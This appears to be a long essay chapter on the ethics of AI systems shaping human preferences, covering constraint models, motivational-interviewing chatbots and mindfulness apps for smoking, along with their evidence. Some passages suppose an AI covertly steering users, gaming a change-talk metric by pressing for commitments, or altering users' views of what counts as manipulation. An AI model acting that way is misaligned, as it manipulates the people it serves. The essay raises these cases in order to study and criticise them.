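In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think ParetoUD is too cautious because it would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They start by dividing a person's preferences into four layers. Ruth might want a cigarette now (a short-term want), use cigarette breaks to get away from her desk (a practical goal), think of herself as someone who keeps her promises (part of her identity) and care about her family (a value).

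In their model, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole period, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits the total conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is at the end, compared with how they would judge a readily available alternative.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the person's preferences move, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
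- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences do not, on average, grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The layers improve on a single score because they let us describe what is wrong with a feed that satisfies what Colin wants late at night at the expense of what he cares about the next morning. Kanwal and Tran also separate the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames a choice. This would help to show whether Colin's habit came from the ranking algorithm or from a designer's decision to make the "next" button very large.

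Inner coherence is harder to defend as a constraint. Imran wants both to quit and to smoke, and an assistant could end the conflict by talking him out of either desire. A contented smoker may feel no conflict until the assistant answers his question about his lungs, so a strict limit on conflict would discourage an honest answer. Kanwal and Tran do propose that systems should help people bring their practical goals into line with their deeper commitments. That would favour helping Imran quit if quitting is his deeper wish, but the formula measures only the amount of conflict.

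They describe the model as a sketch and leave the measures, limits and baselines for others to settle. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for harms such as addiction, where intervening may be needed to preserve a person's agency. That seems right for someone who has lost control of a habit, but a Buddhist designer could stretch this exception much further by treating every craving as a mild addiction.

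### Approval that comes only afterwards

The main weakness is Kanwal and Tran's definition of reflective endorsement, which relies on the person's preferences after the system has finished influencing them. Colin, calm after ten steps of training, would approve of the training, but he would approve just as warmly of ten steps of autoplay if they had left him hooked. A successful manipulator could obtain the same approval, just as one could obtain gratitude like Nanda's toward the Buddha.

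Bounded influence does not separate the two cases either, since the coach and the feed move Colin equally far and fast. Epistemic integrity would rule out a feed that relied on false beliefs, but it could still allow one that showed him nothing untrue and saved a football video for when he was most tired. Empowerment might rule out that feed if the feed left him less able to choose how to spend his evenings. So the five constraints together offer more protection than endorsement alone, but the protection comes from the constraints other than endorsement.

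Asking people afterwards whether a system manipulated them doesn't solve the problem, because the system may have influenced their answer. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation. Its users might come to regard hidden influence, or influence that bypasses their reason, as legitimate persuasion.

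Later approval is still some evidence in favour of the training. If Ruth finished it and wished she had never started, that would be strong evidence against it, because the training could have made her approve of it and didn't. Her approval would be weaker evidence in its favour, but stronger if she had also approved beforehand and still approved after the immediate effects wore off. Kanwal and Tran suggest that others could measure endorsement over a period instead of at a single point. If that period began before the training, the measure would include Ruth's earlier views.

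Researchers have begun to look for unwelcome changes of this kind in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a scheme for classifying chatbot conversations that includes a category called value judgement distortion, for cases where the AI changes someone's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values. For example, the AI might offer confident moral verdicts that the person accepts uncritically. A transcript can show whether someone questioned a verdict, but it gives much less evidence about which values were authentic, especially if the person had already changed before the conversation started.

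A system should not distrust every later opinion, either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when someone's moral preferences shift over time, the judgement an AI should follow depends on why they shifted. The later judgement may be the better guide if the person has deliberated more by the time they give it, but the earlier one may be better if they have since stopped paying attention to the information in front of them.

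### Preferences about how preferences change

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences, which are close to Frankfurt's second-order desires, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. The numbers so far don't capture this distinction. Ruth might be happy to lose her craving through practice but object to losing it through subliminal messages, even if the result were the same.

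Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influences on preferences interfere with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they want what they want. On this account, learning and deliberate character planning are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. Secretly making a feed less enticing would also be unacceptable.

The distinction also suggests a way to fix the model. Carroll and colleagues propose letting reward functions score the change from one self to another as well as the actions. Suppose the craving Ruth still scores each training session at −3, but adds a single score of +35 for becoming calm through exercises she chose. Ten sessions would then total +5, and training would be permissible if the calm Ruth also approved. If she gave −35 to becoming calm through a feed that someone had secretly altered, the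 same ten steps would total −65, so the coach and the feed would no longer have the same numbers.

Someone could also give +35 to becoming hooked on a television series, and autoplay would then be permissible under the model. That is probably right, since people sometimes ask a friend for a series they won't be able to stop watching.

Franklin and colleagues also point out that requiring true preferences to emerge from calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel theirs emerge in the more emotional parts of life. This is a problem for anyone who wants to defer to a calm, informed self. Colin might say that he knows what he likes when laughing at a video, rather than when filling in a questionnaire about it. A designer can disagree with him, but can't present the disagreement as a neutral finding about what he wants. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference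 should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so Ruth's passing wish that she liked wine less would not justify a campaign to put her off it.

### Giving the earlier self too much say

Even if approval given afterwards is suspect, letting the earlier self decide everything could hold people to their old values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it gradually: M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t), where λ is the speed of learning. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards its estimate by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. An assistant that learns slowly and has a strong influence therefore pulls its user back towards the values they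 used to hold.

Suppose Ruth's assistant closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week. If she quit smoking today and didn't relapse, it would take about seven weeks to get halfway to treating her as a non-smoker. Until then, it might keep planning her breaks around cigarettes.

In these simulations, a fixed strength of influence could stop individuals and groups from adapting when conditions changed, while a more adaptive approach reduced the problem. The model also allows for what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. People use an assistant more when it matches their values, so a user can remain satisfied with an assistant while both drift out of touch with the world. The results depend on assumptions about how people behave. The model also treats values as better when they fit the surrounding society, so a monk who had given up everything his neighbours wanted would score badly. However,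 the risk of holding people to their past selves does not depend on that assumption.

The earlier self may also be unable to judge the change. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't fully appreciate in advance. Ruth, who has smoked since she was sixteen, may not know what a day without craving is like.

One compromise, taken from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to give weight to the values of past, present and future selves and add them up. In Colin's example, if his craving self had weight w and his calm self had the rest, constant training would total −30w + 20(1 − w), or 20 − 50w. Training would be better than inaction whenever the craving self had less than 40% of the weight. But the formula doesn't determine w, and it would give the same result for the hooked Colin's autoplay.

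It seems better to give the earlier and later Ruth different powers than to give their preferences different weights. The earlier Ruth should decide whether the training starts and which methods the assistant may use, because nobody has yet altered her wants. The later Ruth should be able to stop the training or change its aim, because she knows what it is like. If she misses standing outside with her colleagues more than she expected, the assistant shouldn't tell her that she agreed to this in January. It could suggest that she still join them, but without cigarettes.

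## Can a chatbot change desires by drawing out a person's own reasons?

Ruth can authorise her training because she already wants to quit. Imran wants to quit on Monday but has changed his mind by Friday. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people like him that helps them voice their own reasons for change. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, after working with people who had drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick.

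### How the method works

Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Conversations about Change*, argue that most people with a bad habit already know its drawbacks and have mixed feelings about it. Helpers instinctively explain why they should stop. But someone with mixed feelings who hears only one side will usually defend the other, and people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. So the counsellor should get the client to make the case for change. Miller and Rollnick call a client's statements in favour of changing "change talk" and statements in favour of carrying on "sustain talk".

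They also ask counsellors to adopt an attitude that they long described as partnership, acceptance, compassion and evocation. The counsellor treats clients as experts on themselves, doesn't judge them, puts their interests first, and draws out their motives instead of supplying new ones. *The Mind and Heart When Helping* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023) replaces evocation with empowerment, which still includes evoking people's strengths. They compare the counsellor to a guide whom a traveller hires in a foreign country. This guide resembles the accountant who gives directions to Rājagaha, but also walks alongside the traveller.

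The basic skills are open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. Suppose a counsellor asks Imran how he feels about his smoking (an open question). He says that it's the only thing that calms him down after work (sustain talk), but that he got out of breath playing football on Sunday (change talk). "You miss being able to play a whole match," the counsellor says (a reflection, which goes a little beyond his words). Imran says he does, and that he once managed three weeks without a cigarette (more change talk). The counsellor says that three weeks must have taken determination (an affirmation) and asks what helped (another open question). Imran says that chewing gum and avoiding the pub helped.

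The counsellor then sums up that smoking helps Imran unwind, but he misses being fit and has gone three weeks without smoking before. "So what do you think you'll do?" she asks. She has given no advice and said nothing he would dispute. But she asked about the football and the three weeks, and never asked what he enjoys about smoking.

### What human counsellors achieve

Motivational interviewing works modestly well. A 2010 meta-analysis by Lundahl and colleagues combined 119 studies of smoking, drinking, drug use, diet and other behaviour. Compared with weak alternatives such as a waiting list, the method improved outcomes by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, which would put the average client ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Compared with other specific treatments, the difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

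The evidence on smoking is mixed. A 2019 Cochrane review by Lindson and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether motivational interviewing helps more people quit than no treatment does. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 review as showing that it works better than no intervention for tobacco, alcohol and cannabis.

It is less clear why motivational interviewing works. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) reviews the evidence that change talk leads to change. Counsellors do affect how much change talk they hear. In one experiment, the same counsellors used a confrontational style with some problem drinkers and motivational interviewing with others, chosen at random. The clients who received motivational interviewing produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance.

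The link from talk to behaviour is weaker. In that experiment, clients who resisted more went on to drink more over the next two years, but the amount of change talk did not predict drinking. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then analysed recordings from a drug treatment trial and found that commitment that grew stronger during the session predicted abstinence. Yet in a study of 1,055 short conversations about alcohol, statements about being able to change predicted drinking a year later, while statements of commitment did not. Because researchers tried several measures and different ones predicted behaviour in different studies, some of these results are probably due to chance.

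Even if change talk reliably predicts change, it might not cause it, since people who are about to change have more reason to talk about it. Miller and Rose accept this. They doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would help anyone, and suggest that change talk may be a sign of a private decision, as an engagement ring is.

A trial with problem drinkers gives better evidence on whether the steering matters. Therapy based on motivational interviewing reduced heavy drinking more than nondirective counselling did, which suggests that drawing out change talk adds something to sympathetic listening. This matters ethically because, if listening alone worked as well, counsellors could stop steering without making the therapy less effective.

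### Chatbots that make smokers more confident

Researchers at the University of Toronto have built a series of chatbots, called MIBot, to move ambivalent smokers towards deciding to quit. In *Engaging Unmotivated Smokers to Move Toward Quitting*, Almusharraf, Rose and Selby (2020) argue for automating this counselling because counsellors are scarce and expensive, and most smokers are not currently motivated to quit. Among 97 smokers who used a scripted version, confidence that they could quit rose by 0.8 points on an 11-point scale within a week. It rose by 1.3 points with a later, partly scripted version.

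In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, instead of a script. They paid 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day to have one typed conversation with it, which typically took 19 minutes. Beforehand and a week later, participants rated from 0 to 10 their confidence that they could quit, the importance of quitting and their readiness to quit straight away. Average confidence rose from 2.8 to 4.5, importance rose by half a point, and readiness hardly changed. About 60% of participants became more confident, and 14% became less confident.

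The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase in confidence might have happened anyway. The researchers had selected mainly people with low confidence, and unusually low scores tend to rise when people answer again. Confidence does predict successful quitting, but Imran could become more confident that he could quit and still want a cigarette as much as ever.

An automated assessment found that 98% of the chatbot's remarks were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in good demonstrations by human counsellors. But participants gave it 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46. It also did badly on showing interest in participants as whole people.

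Olafsson, O'Leary and Bickmore reported in 2019 that even "coerced change-talk" with a conversational agent made people more confident about changing, so higher confidence doesn't show that people have found reasons of their own.

*New Doc on the Block*, a 2025 review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, found 15 studies, only three of them randomised trials. All three tested chatbots for smokers from one group of researchers. In one trial, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, the motivational chatbot did no better than a neutral one at engaging smokers or building a working relationship with them. The other two trials compared a motivational chatbot with one that confronted smokers. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence* concludes that nobody yet knows whether motivational interviewing by language models is as good as usual care.

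### Chatbots that help smokers quit

Trials that measure how many people quit smoking have mostly tested chatbots that offer broader coaching. QuitBot, from the Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle, offers 42 days of two- to three-minute conversations about setting a quit date, medication, triggers and relapse. It follows US clinical guidelines and is not specifically motivational interviewing.

In *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation*, Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned smokers who wanted to quit within two weeks to the chatbot QuitBot, to a free government text-messaging programme or to a group that had to wait for QuitBot. Three months later, among the 404 people analysed, 31% of the QuitBot group said they had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 35% of the texting group and 7% of the waiting group. The difference between QuitBot and the texts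 was not significant, so the conversations seem to have helped about as much as automatic messages.

The researchers emphasise a more flattering comparison. Among people who completed their programme, 63% of QuitBot users had quit, against 38.5% of those who got texts. But only 62 of the 200 people assigned to QuitBot completed it, compared with 117 of 149 in the texting group. Completing QuitBot meant having a conversation every day for six weeks, while the texts arrived whether or not anyone answered them. People who had started smoking again may well have stopped talking to QuitBot, which would leave mainly successful quitters among those who completed it.

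This trial used an early version of the chatbot that could not answer open questions, which frustrated people. The researchers later added a language model. They have also run a larger trial comparing the chatbot with the same texts, with 1,647 smokers and a year of follow-up. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Innovative Conversational Agent (Quitbot) for Smoking Cessation* lists that trial as completed but gives no results.

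A much larger experiment shows how easily such figures mislead. *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement* analysed 57,214 users of the Smoke Free app. After a month, 15.8% of those offered a chatbot reported that they had quit, against 7.1% of the rest, if everyone who did not answer the survey counts as a smoker. Among people who did answer, the figures were 79.5% and 73.3%. These results imply that people offered the chatbot were about twice as likely to answer, so much of the apparent doubling in quitting could come from the chatbot making people more willing to complete the survey.

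Pooled results still favour chatbots. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites an analysis of five randomised trials with 58,796 participants, in which conversational AI raised the share of people abstinent after six months by 29%. If 10 smokers in 100 would have quit without it, about 13 would quit with it. These trials tested several kinds of counselling, so the figure is weak evidence about motivational interviewing in particular.

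Human support may account for some of the best recent results. In a 2026 trial with 590 people who had recently quit smoking, half got three months of messages from a live counsellor and a chatbot, while the others got eight generic texts. Researchers confirmed abstinence with breath or saliva tests, according to the abstract published by NAQC, a North American association of quitlines. After six months, 46% of the first group were not smoking, compared with 36% of the second, Pharmacy Daily reported. Because the first group got both kinds of support, the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the counsellor's.

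### Craving, drinking and eating

Few of these studies measured craving itself. *Chatting your way to quitting*, a 2025 study of smokers using a chatbot, found that their cravings fell and that 18.6% stayed abstinent throughout. It recommended follow-up randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* describes another programme in which craving fell by an average of only 0.6 points, although 64% of participants were continuously abstinent after 24 weeks. Craving usually fades once people stop smoking, so a fall in craving doesn't show that the conversations weakened it directly. The conversations may have helped people hold out until it faded.

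There is less evidence on alcohol and eating. Steenstra and colleagues built a virtual alcohol counsellor in 2024 and compared its skill at motivational interviewing with that of human counsellors. This comparison does not show whether the counsellor reduces drinking. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) used motivational interviewing with people who were ambivalent about their diet, and focused on their reflection and intentions.

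Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial of a therapy chatbot whose users improved more than people on a waiting list. Some participants were at risk of an eating disorder, and a weaker desire for food is not necessarily an improvement for such people. A chatbot that drew out their reasons for eating less could make their condition worse.

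*Bloom* (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to an exercise app with or without an AI coach for four weeks. Those with the coach came to believe more strongly that exercise was good for them and spent over five times as long in the app, but their wearable devices showed no clear advantage in how much they moved. Measuring only beliefs would have made the coach look successful.

### Is this steering?

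Motivational interviewing is directional, though it seems to respect autonomy because the reasons come from the client. UNC School of Medicine (2025) defines it as strengthening a person's motivation for "a specific goal", and Miller and Rose describe the counsellor as responding differently to change talk and sustain talk. Miller and Rollnick remark that any successful salesperson knows to let the other person voice the reasons. They compare a counsellor's effect on motivation to "the volume control on a radio".

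So Imran may think the counsellor is only listening when she is also steering. Miller and Rollnick draw on the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people learn what they think partly by hearing themselves talk. If Bem was right, a counsellor who draws out four reasons to quit for every reason to smoke gives Imran a biased sample of his own opinions. Each one is sincere, but together they mislead him about what he thinks overall. This looks suspect on the accounts of manipulation discussed earlier if he doesn't know she is doing it.

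Part of the steering in the 2025 MIBot came from a second copy of the model, which automatically screened each reply before the smoker saw it. If a reply clearly encouraged the smoker to keep smoking, the chatbot had to try again, but neutral reflections were allowed through. This is a sensible precaution in a stop-smoking service, but it makes the conversation less open to a decision to keep smoking than to a decision to quit.

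Miller and Rollnick reply that the method is not for getting people to do what the counsellor wants. They admit that some practitioners have used its skills to serve themselves, and say this is why it is essential to have compassion, which they define as giving priority to the client's well-being. The counsellor should look for goals shared with the client. On Psychwire, a training site, Rollnick imagines a client who is addicted to heroin, works as a prostitute and loves her daughter. He says he would ask her permission to give advice, give it openly, stress that the choice was hers, and respect her decision.

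They also accept that for some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney, the counsellor should have no preferred outcome and should explore both sides evenly. If a client keeps defending the status quo, she can accept and reflect his view, which the Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* calls "coming alongside".

This answer works well for Ruth, whose goal is to quit, but less well for Colin. Compassion isn't enough to decide his case, since strong paternalists also act for the other person's good. Miller and Rollnick write that some people need to change "at least in the opinion of others" but see little reason to, and that becoming ambivalent would be a step forward for them. If Colin's assistant set out to make him ambivalent, it would be creating the wish to change that it later treated as his permission.

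Imran's case is harder because both quitting and smoking are among his own goals. A counsellor who draws out only his reasons to quit has chosen between those goals for him, at least provisionally. She can defend this if he knows she is doing it. Someone who walks into a stop-smoking clinic knows that the staff want him to quit, but nothing tells Imran that the assistant on his phone is encouraging him to quit when it asks about his football. The assistant should tell him that it would like to help him think about quitting, and offer to go through both sides evenly instead.

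Disclosure might make the method only slightly less effective. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a label and a warning barely reduced the chatbot's influence. That result is also a reason to let Imran end the conversation easily rather than rely on disclosure alone.

The neutrality rule would restrict a Buddhist designer much more than a stop-smoking clinic. The harm from smoking is well established, and most smokers say they want to quit. Marta's wish for a car and the young cellist's wish to beat her rivals are more like the decision about a kidney, because reasonable people could settle them either way. But a designer who thinks that all craving causes suffering prefers one outcome in nearly every conversation. Unless a user has asked for help with a particular craving, the assistant should explore both sides.

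### One counsellor for millions of people

Scale is a strong argument for using chatbots. Bricker and colleagues report that 70% of the world's 1.3 billion smokers want to quit, but that a health professional helps with only 5% of attempts. If the 29% improvement held up, and 10% of smokers would have quit anyway, a chatbot that reached a million smokers would help about 29,000 more of them quit.

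Using one chatbot for many people also removes some protection against bias. Human counsellors differ in skill and in what they think people should do, so no single counsellor's bias reaches everybody. A company can change the bias of every conversation overnight by editing the chatbot's instructions. The final instructions for the 2025 MIBot fit on about a page. By changing a few words, a vape company could use the same open questions and reflections to draw out smokers' reasons for switching to its product, and each customer would feel that the idea was their own.

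Developers could also make the steering worse by training a chatbot to draw out change talk. Ali and colleagues built software that measures the share of change talk in a conversation, which was 59% for MIBot. The measure is useful for research, but a chatbot rewarded for raising it could game it as easily as reports of weaker craving. Miller and Rose note that people sometimes profess commitments they don't intend to keep, and the chatbot might learn to press Imran for them.

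Pressing people can also backfire. In one trial that Miller and Rose discuss, therapists followed a manual, written by Miller, that required them to give every client feedback and agree a plan in a single session. Among clients who later did badly, commitment to giving up drugs fell at those two points. A skilled counsellor would have noticed and slowed down, but the manual required therapists to carry on. The 2025 MIBot is instructed to go back if a smoker becomes hesitant or defensive. If a developer left out that instruction, the chatbot could make the same mistake with every user.

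Memory makes selective listening more powerful. In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, the Toronto researchers used GPT-4 to write reflections that connect what a smoker says now with what he said earlier. Such reflections can make people feel understood, and human counsellors use them too. But a counsellor might see Imran five times, while his assistant could keep a record of everything he says about smoking for years.

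Suppose the assistant has stored 200 of Imran's remarks, half of them in favour of quitting. If it repeats only that half, it will seem to him that he has always wanted to quit. He should be able to see the other hundred, and to delete any remark he no longer wants the assistant to use. If it reminds him on Friday night of what he said on Monday, it should also remind him of what he said the Friday before.

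## Do mindfulness apps reduce craving for cigarettes and food?

Ruth also agreed to practise watching an urge rise and pass. Several phone apps teach this as part of mindfulness, which psychologists usually define as paying attention to present experience without judging it. Unlike motivational interviewing, which works through what people say about smoking, these apps prompt users to notice what an urge feels like and what a cigarette does for them.

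An app like this could help Ruth smoke less in three ways. After a late shift, she might feel a weaker urge to smoke, feel the same urge but go home without acting on it, or no longer expect a cigarette to make her feel much better. A weaker urge or a lower expectation would change what she wants, while learning not to act on the urge would only make her freer to refuse it.

### How attention might weaken a habit

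The theory behind the best-known apps comes from the psychiatrist Judson Brewer and his colleagues at Brown University. *App-Based Mindfulness Training Predicts Reductions in Smoking Behavior by Engaging Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Smith and Brewer, 2022) explains smoking as a loop. A cue, such as a boss shouting, triggers an urge to smoke. Smoking brings relief, which makes the person more likely to smoke the next time the boss shouts. After enough repetitions, people light up without thinking about it, and may carry on even when they no longer enjoy it much. Payutto similarly describes craving as an automatic reaction to pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

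Brewer's app, Craving to Quit, has smokers examine the urge and the reward, whereas other programmes often teach them to avoid cues or change their beliefs about smoking. When Ruth wanted a cigarette, she pressed the "Want-O-Meter" button. The app prompted her to recall how her last cigarette felt in her mouth, throat and lungs, how it smelled, and how she felt afterwards. She then rated her craving and decided whether to smoke. If she smoked, she paid attention to the sensations. If she didn't, she followed a short recording called RAIN, which teaches people to recognise, accept, investigate and note what a craving feels like. Either way, she finished by rating how content she felt.

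One patient wrote that mindful smoking "smells like stinky cheese and tastes like chemicals." The app steers people somewhat towards this conclusion, because it directs their attention to their lungs and the smell but doesn't mention the pleasure of ten minutes outside with a colleague. People can still report that they enjoyed the cigarette, though.

### Three disappointing cigarettes

Taylor and colleagues model this learning with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which dates from 1972:

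new value = old value + learning rate × (experienced reward − old value)

The value is how rewarding a person expects the next cigarette to be. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much a surprise changes that expectation.

The researchers fitted the model to 108 people who had used Craving to Quit. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average user began by expecting 0.41 from smoking and 0.23 from riding out the urge, and had a learning rate of 0.13. Suppose Ruth starts with these numbers and, now that she is paying attention, finds three cigarettes in a row slightly unpleasant, at −0.20 each:

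- first cigarette: 0.41 + 0.13 × (−0.20 − 0.41) = 0.33
- second cigarette: 0.33 + 0.13 × (−0.20 − 0.33) = 0.26
- third cigarette: 0.26 + 0.13 × (−0.20 − 0.26) = 0.20

Each cigarette lowers the value the smoker expects from smoking, but by a little less than the one before, because it surprises her less. After the third, she expects less from smoking than from riding out the urge.

A second equation turns these values into choices:

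chance of smoking = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of smoking − value of riding it out)))

β measures how consistently someone picks the option with the higher value, and it averaged 16.68 among the 108 users. If the value of riding out the urge stays at 0.23, the chance that Ruth chooses to smoke falls from 95% to 84% after the first cigarette, 63% after the second and 38% after the third.

By the same rule, if Colin paid close attention to a cigarette and enjoyed it more than he expected, its value to him would rise. In this respect, the method is fairer than drawing out only someone's reasons to quit. Correcting a smoker's overestimate of how good his next cigarette will feel is easier to defend than telling him what to care about.

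Among the 108 users, the chance of choosing to smoke fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each use of the tool, and the expected value of smoking also fell. Once the researchers took expected value into account, the number of uses no longer predicted smoking. They treat this as preliminary support for the theory, but the support is weak because they had no comparison group and included only people who had used the tool at least ten times. They also chose each person's starting values and learning rate to match that person's decisions to smoke, so it is not surprising that the resulting values tracked those decisions. Users' ratings of how content they felt after smoking fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The number of mindfulness lessons they had completed made no difference.

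### Do the apps help people quit?

The most impressive result came from group classes rather than an app. Brewer's *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation* describes a 2011 trial as the first to compare mindfulness training with "gold-standard" treatment. Smokers attended four weeks of group sessions in either mindfulness or the American Lung Association's standard programme. Four months later, 31% of the mindfulness group had not smoked in the previous week, compared with 6% of the other group. Brewer's website calls this "5x better", but the trial had 88 people, and the ratio depends on fewer than 20 who had quit.

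The app did not repeat this success. *Craving to Quit* (Garrison, Pal and colleagues, including Brewer, 2018) compared it with a version that only asked people to record their cravings and smoking during the day. Among the 325 people who started, 9.8% of the mindfulness group and 12.1% of the recording group were abstinent six months later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recording a craving also makes people notice it, and both groups became more mindful, so the comparison may have been too demanding a test of the app. The 2011 classes may have worked partly because people had a teacher and a group.

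iCanQuit, an app based on a related therapy, did better. The Fred Hutch researchers who made QuitBot based it on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to let unwanted feelings be there while they act on what matters to them. iCanQuit teaches smokers to accept whatever sets off their smoking, while QuitGuide, a US National Cancer Institute app, teaches them to avoid it. In *Efficacy of Smartphone Applications for Smoking Cessation* (2020), the researchers randomly assigned 2,415 smokers to one app or the other. A year later, 28.2% of iCanQuit users said they had not smoked in the past 30 days, compared with 21.1% of QuitGuide users.

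Dropout does not explain this result, because 87% of participants answered the final survey. Even if everyone who didn't answer was still smoking, the quit rates would be 24.1% for iCanQuit and 18.7% for QuitGuide, or about five more quitters for every 100 people. But participants reported their own smoking, and the apps differed in more than what they taught about urges. *Mechanisms of Smartphone Apps for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, Levin and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first three months people opened iCanQuit about 26 times on average and QuitGuide 7.5 times, so iCanQuit may have worked partly because people liked using it.

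*Mindfulness for smoking cessation* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a Cochrane review, is less encouraging. It covers 21 trials, with 8,186 participants, of programs that included apps, classes and yoga. Where researchers compared mindfulness training with equally intensive help, about 16 people in 100 quit either way, though the true figure for mindfulness could plausibly be from 11 to 24. Results from five trials of acceptance and commitment therapy varied so much that the reviewers did not combine them. The reviewers rated all this evidence as low or very low certainty.

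*Mindfulness-Based Smoking Cessation Enhanced With Mobile Technology (iQuit Mindfully)* cites an older meta-analysis that found abstinence rates of 25.2% with mindfulness and 13.6% with usual care. Part of the difference may be because usual care often involves less help. The result is slightly encouraging for someone choosing between a mindfulness app and nothing, but it gives no clear reason to choose the app over another good programme.

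Studies of newer apps have not settled the question. In *Chatting your way to quitting*, the chatbot study in which smokers' cravings fell, participants also enjoyed the chatbot less over time. *Mindfulness-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Smoking Cessation to Address Cancer-Related Relapse Risk* (2026) describes a prototype that offers exercises at risky moments. The 12 cancer survivors who tried it also received counselling and nicotine patches, so the app's effect can't be separated from theirs. The larger trials tested lessons written in advance. An AI assistant could adapt the exercise to what Ruth says about an urge, which might help, but it could also talk so much that she stops paying attention to the urge.

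### The same urge, obeyed less often

In the trial of Craving to Quit, cravings became weaker and less frequent both among people who had mindfulness lessons and among people who only recorded their cravings, so the decline can't be attributed to the lessons. People who only recorded their cravings smoked more when their cravings were stronger. This link was weaker among those who had the lessons, and weaker still among those who had completed more of them.

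Urges seem to have had less influence on what people did. But the difference between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and people who finish a course may already be better at resisting urges. Garrison and colleagues suggest that the weaker link could eventually help people quit, though it had not done so after six months. An earlier study that Taylor and colleagues cite also found a weaker link after four weeks of mindfulness training. *Can Mindfulness Address Maladaptive Eating Behaviors?*, an article on Brewer's eating programme, reports that short exercises like RAIN weakened the link more than formal meditation did. If so, a two-minute exercise outside the staff entrance might help Ruth more than half an hour of formal meditation.

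Bricker and colleagues asked people in the iCanQuit trial questions such as "How willing are you to notice these bodily sensations without smoking?" On a five-point scale, willingness rose by 0.20 among iCanQuit users and 0.06 among QuitGuide users. In their analysis, greater willingness to feel sensations and emotions accounted for part of iCanQuit's advantage, but greater willingness to have thoughts about smoking did not.

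This is hard to interpret because the researchers measured willingness after three months, when more iCanQuit users had already stopped smoking. Someone who has just gone a month without a cigarette will naturally say she is willing to have an urge and not smoke, so quitting may have increased willingness as well as resulted from it.

A better test would count urges and cigarettes separately. Singh, Starkey and Sargisson (2017) had people do this with an earlier acceptance app in *Using SmartQuit®, an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Smartphone application, to reduce smoking*. Their cigarette intake fell, but the study had only ten participants. Researchers could also randomise moments instead of people, as in the 2025 trial *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation With Wearable Sensors*. An app would decide at random whether to offer a user an exercise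 at a given moment, and researchers could compare what the user did next with and without it.

### What the brain scans found

In *Quitting starts in the brain*, Janes, Datko and colleagues used brain scans to look for the effect. They gave 33 smokers a mindfulness app and 34 others QuitGuide. Before the trial and a month later, they measured how strongly each person's posterior cingulate cortex responded to smoking cues. Brewer's group associates activity in this region with getting caught up in an experience.

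The two groups did not differ in how much their brain responses changed or in how much less they smoked. In the mindfulness group, people whose brain responses fell more also tended to cut down more (r = 0.39). The correlation in the other group was 0.08, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers looked at men and women separately, they found the correlation only in women.

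The scans may also be too unreliable to detect a change. *The effects of approach bias modification on smoking cue-reactivity in individuals who smoke*, a 2026 study of a different treatment, found reliability scores between −0.36 and 0.28 for such measures, where 1 would be perfect. If the same person's response varies this much from one scan to the next, a fall after a month of mindfulness may be only weak evidence that the mindfulness had an effect.

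The publicity made stronger claims. Brown University's press release, *Mindfulness smoking-cessation app can change the brain* (2019), describes the app as effective at reducing self-reported smoking. On his website, Dr. Jud, Brewer calls the result "a true dose response relationship", although the researchers did not assign people to different doses. The same page names him as lead scientist of MindSciences, the company behind the app.

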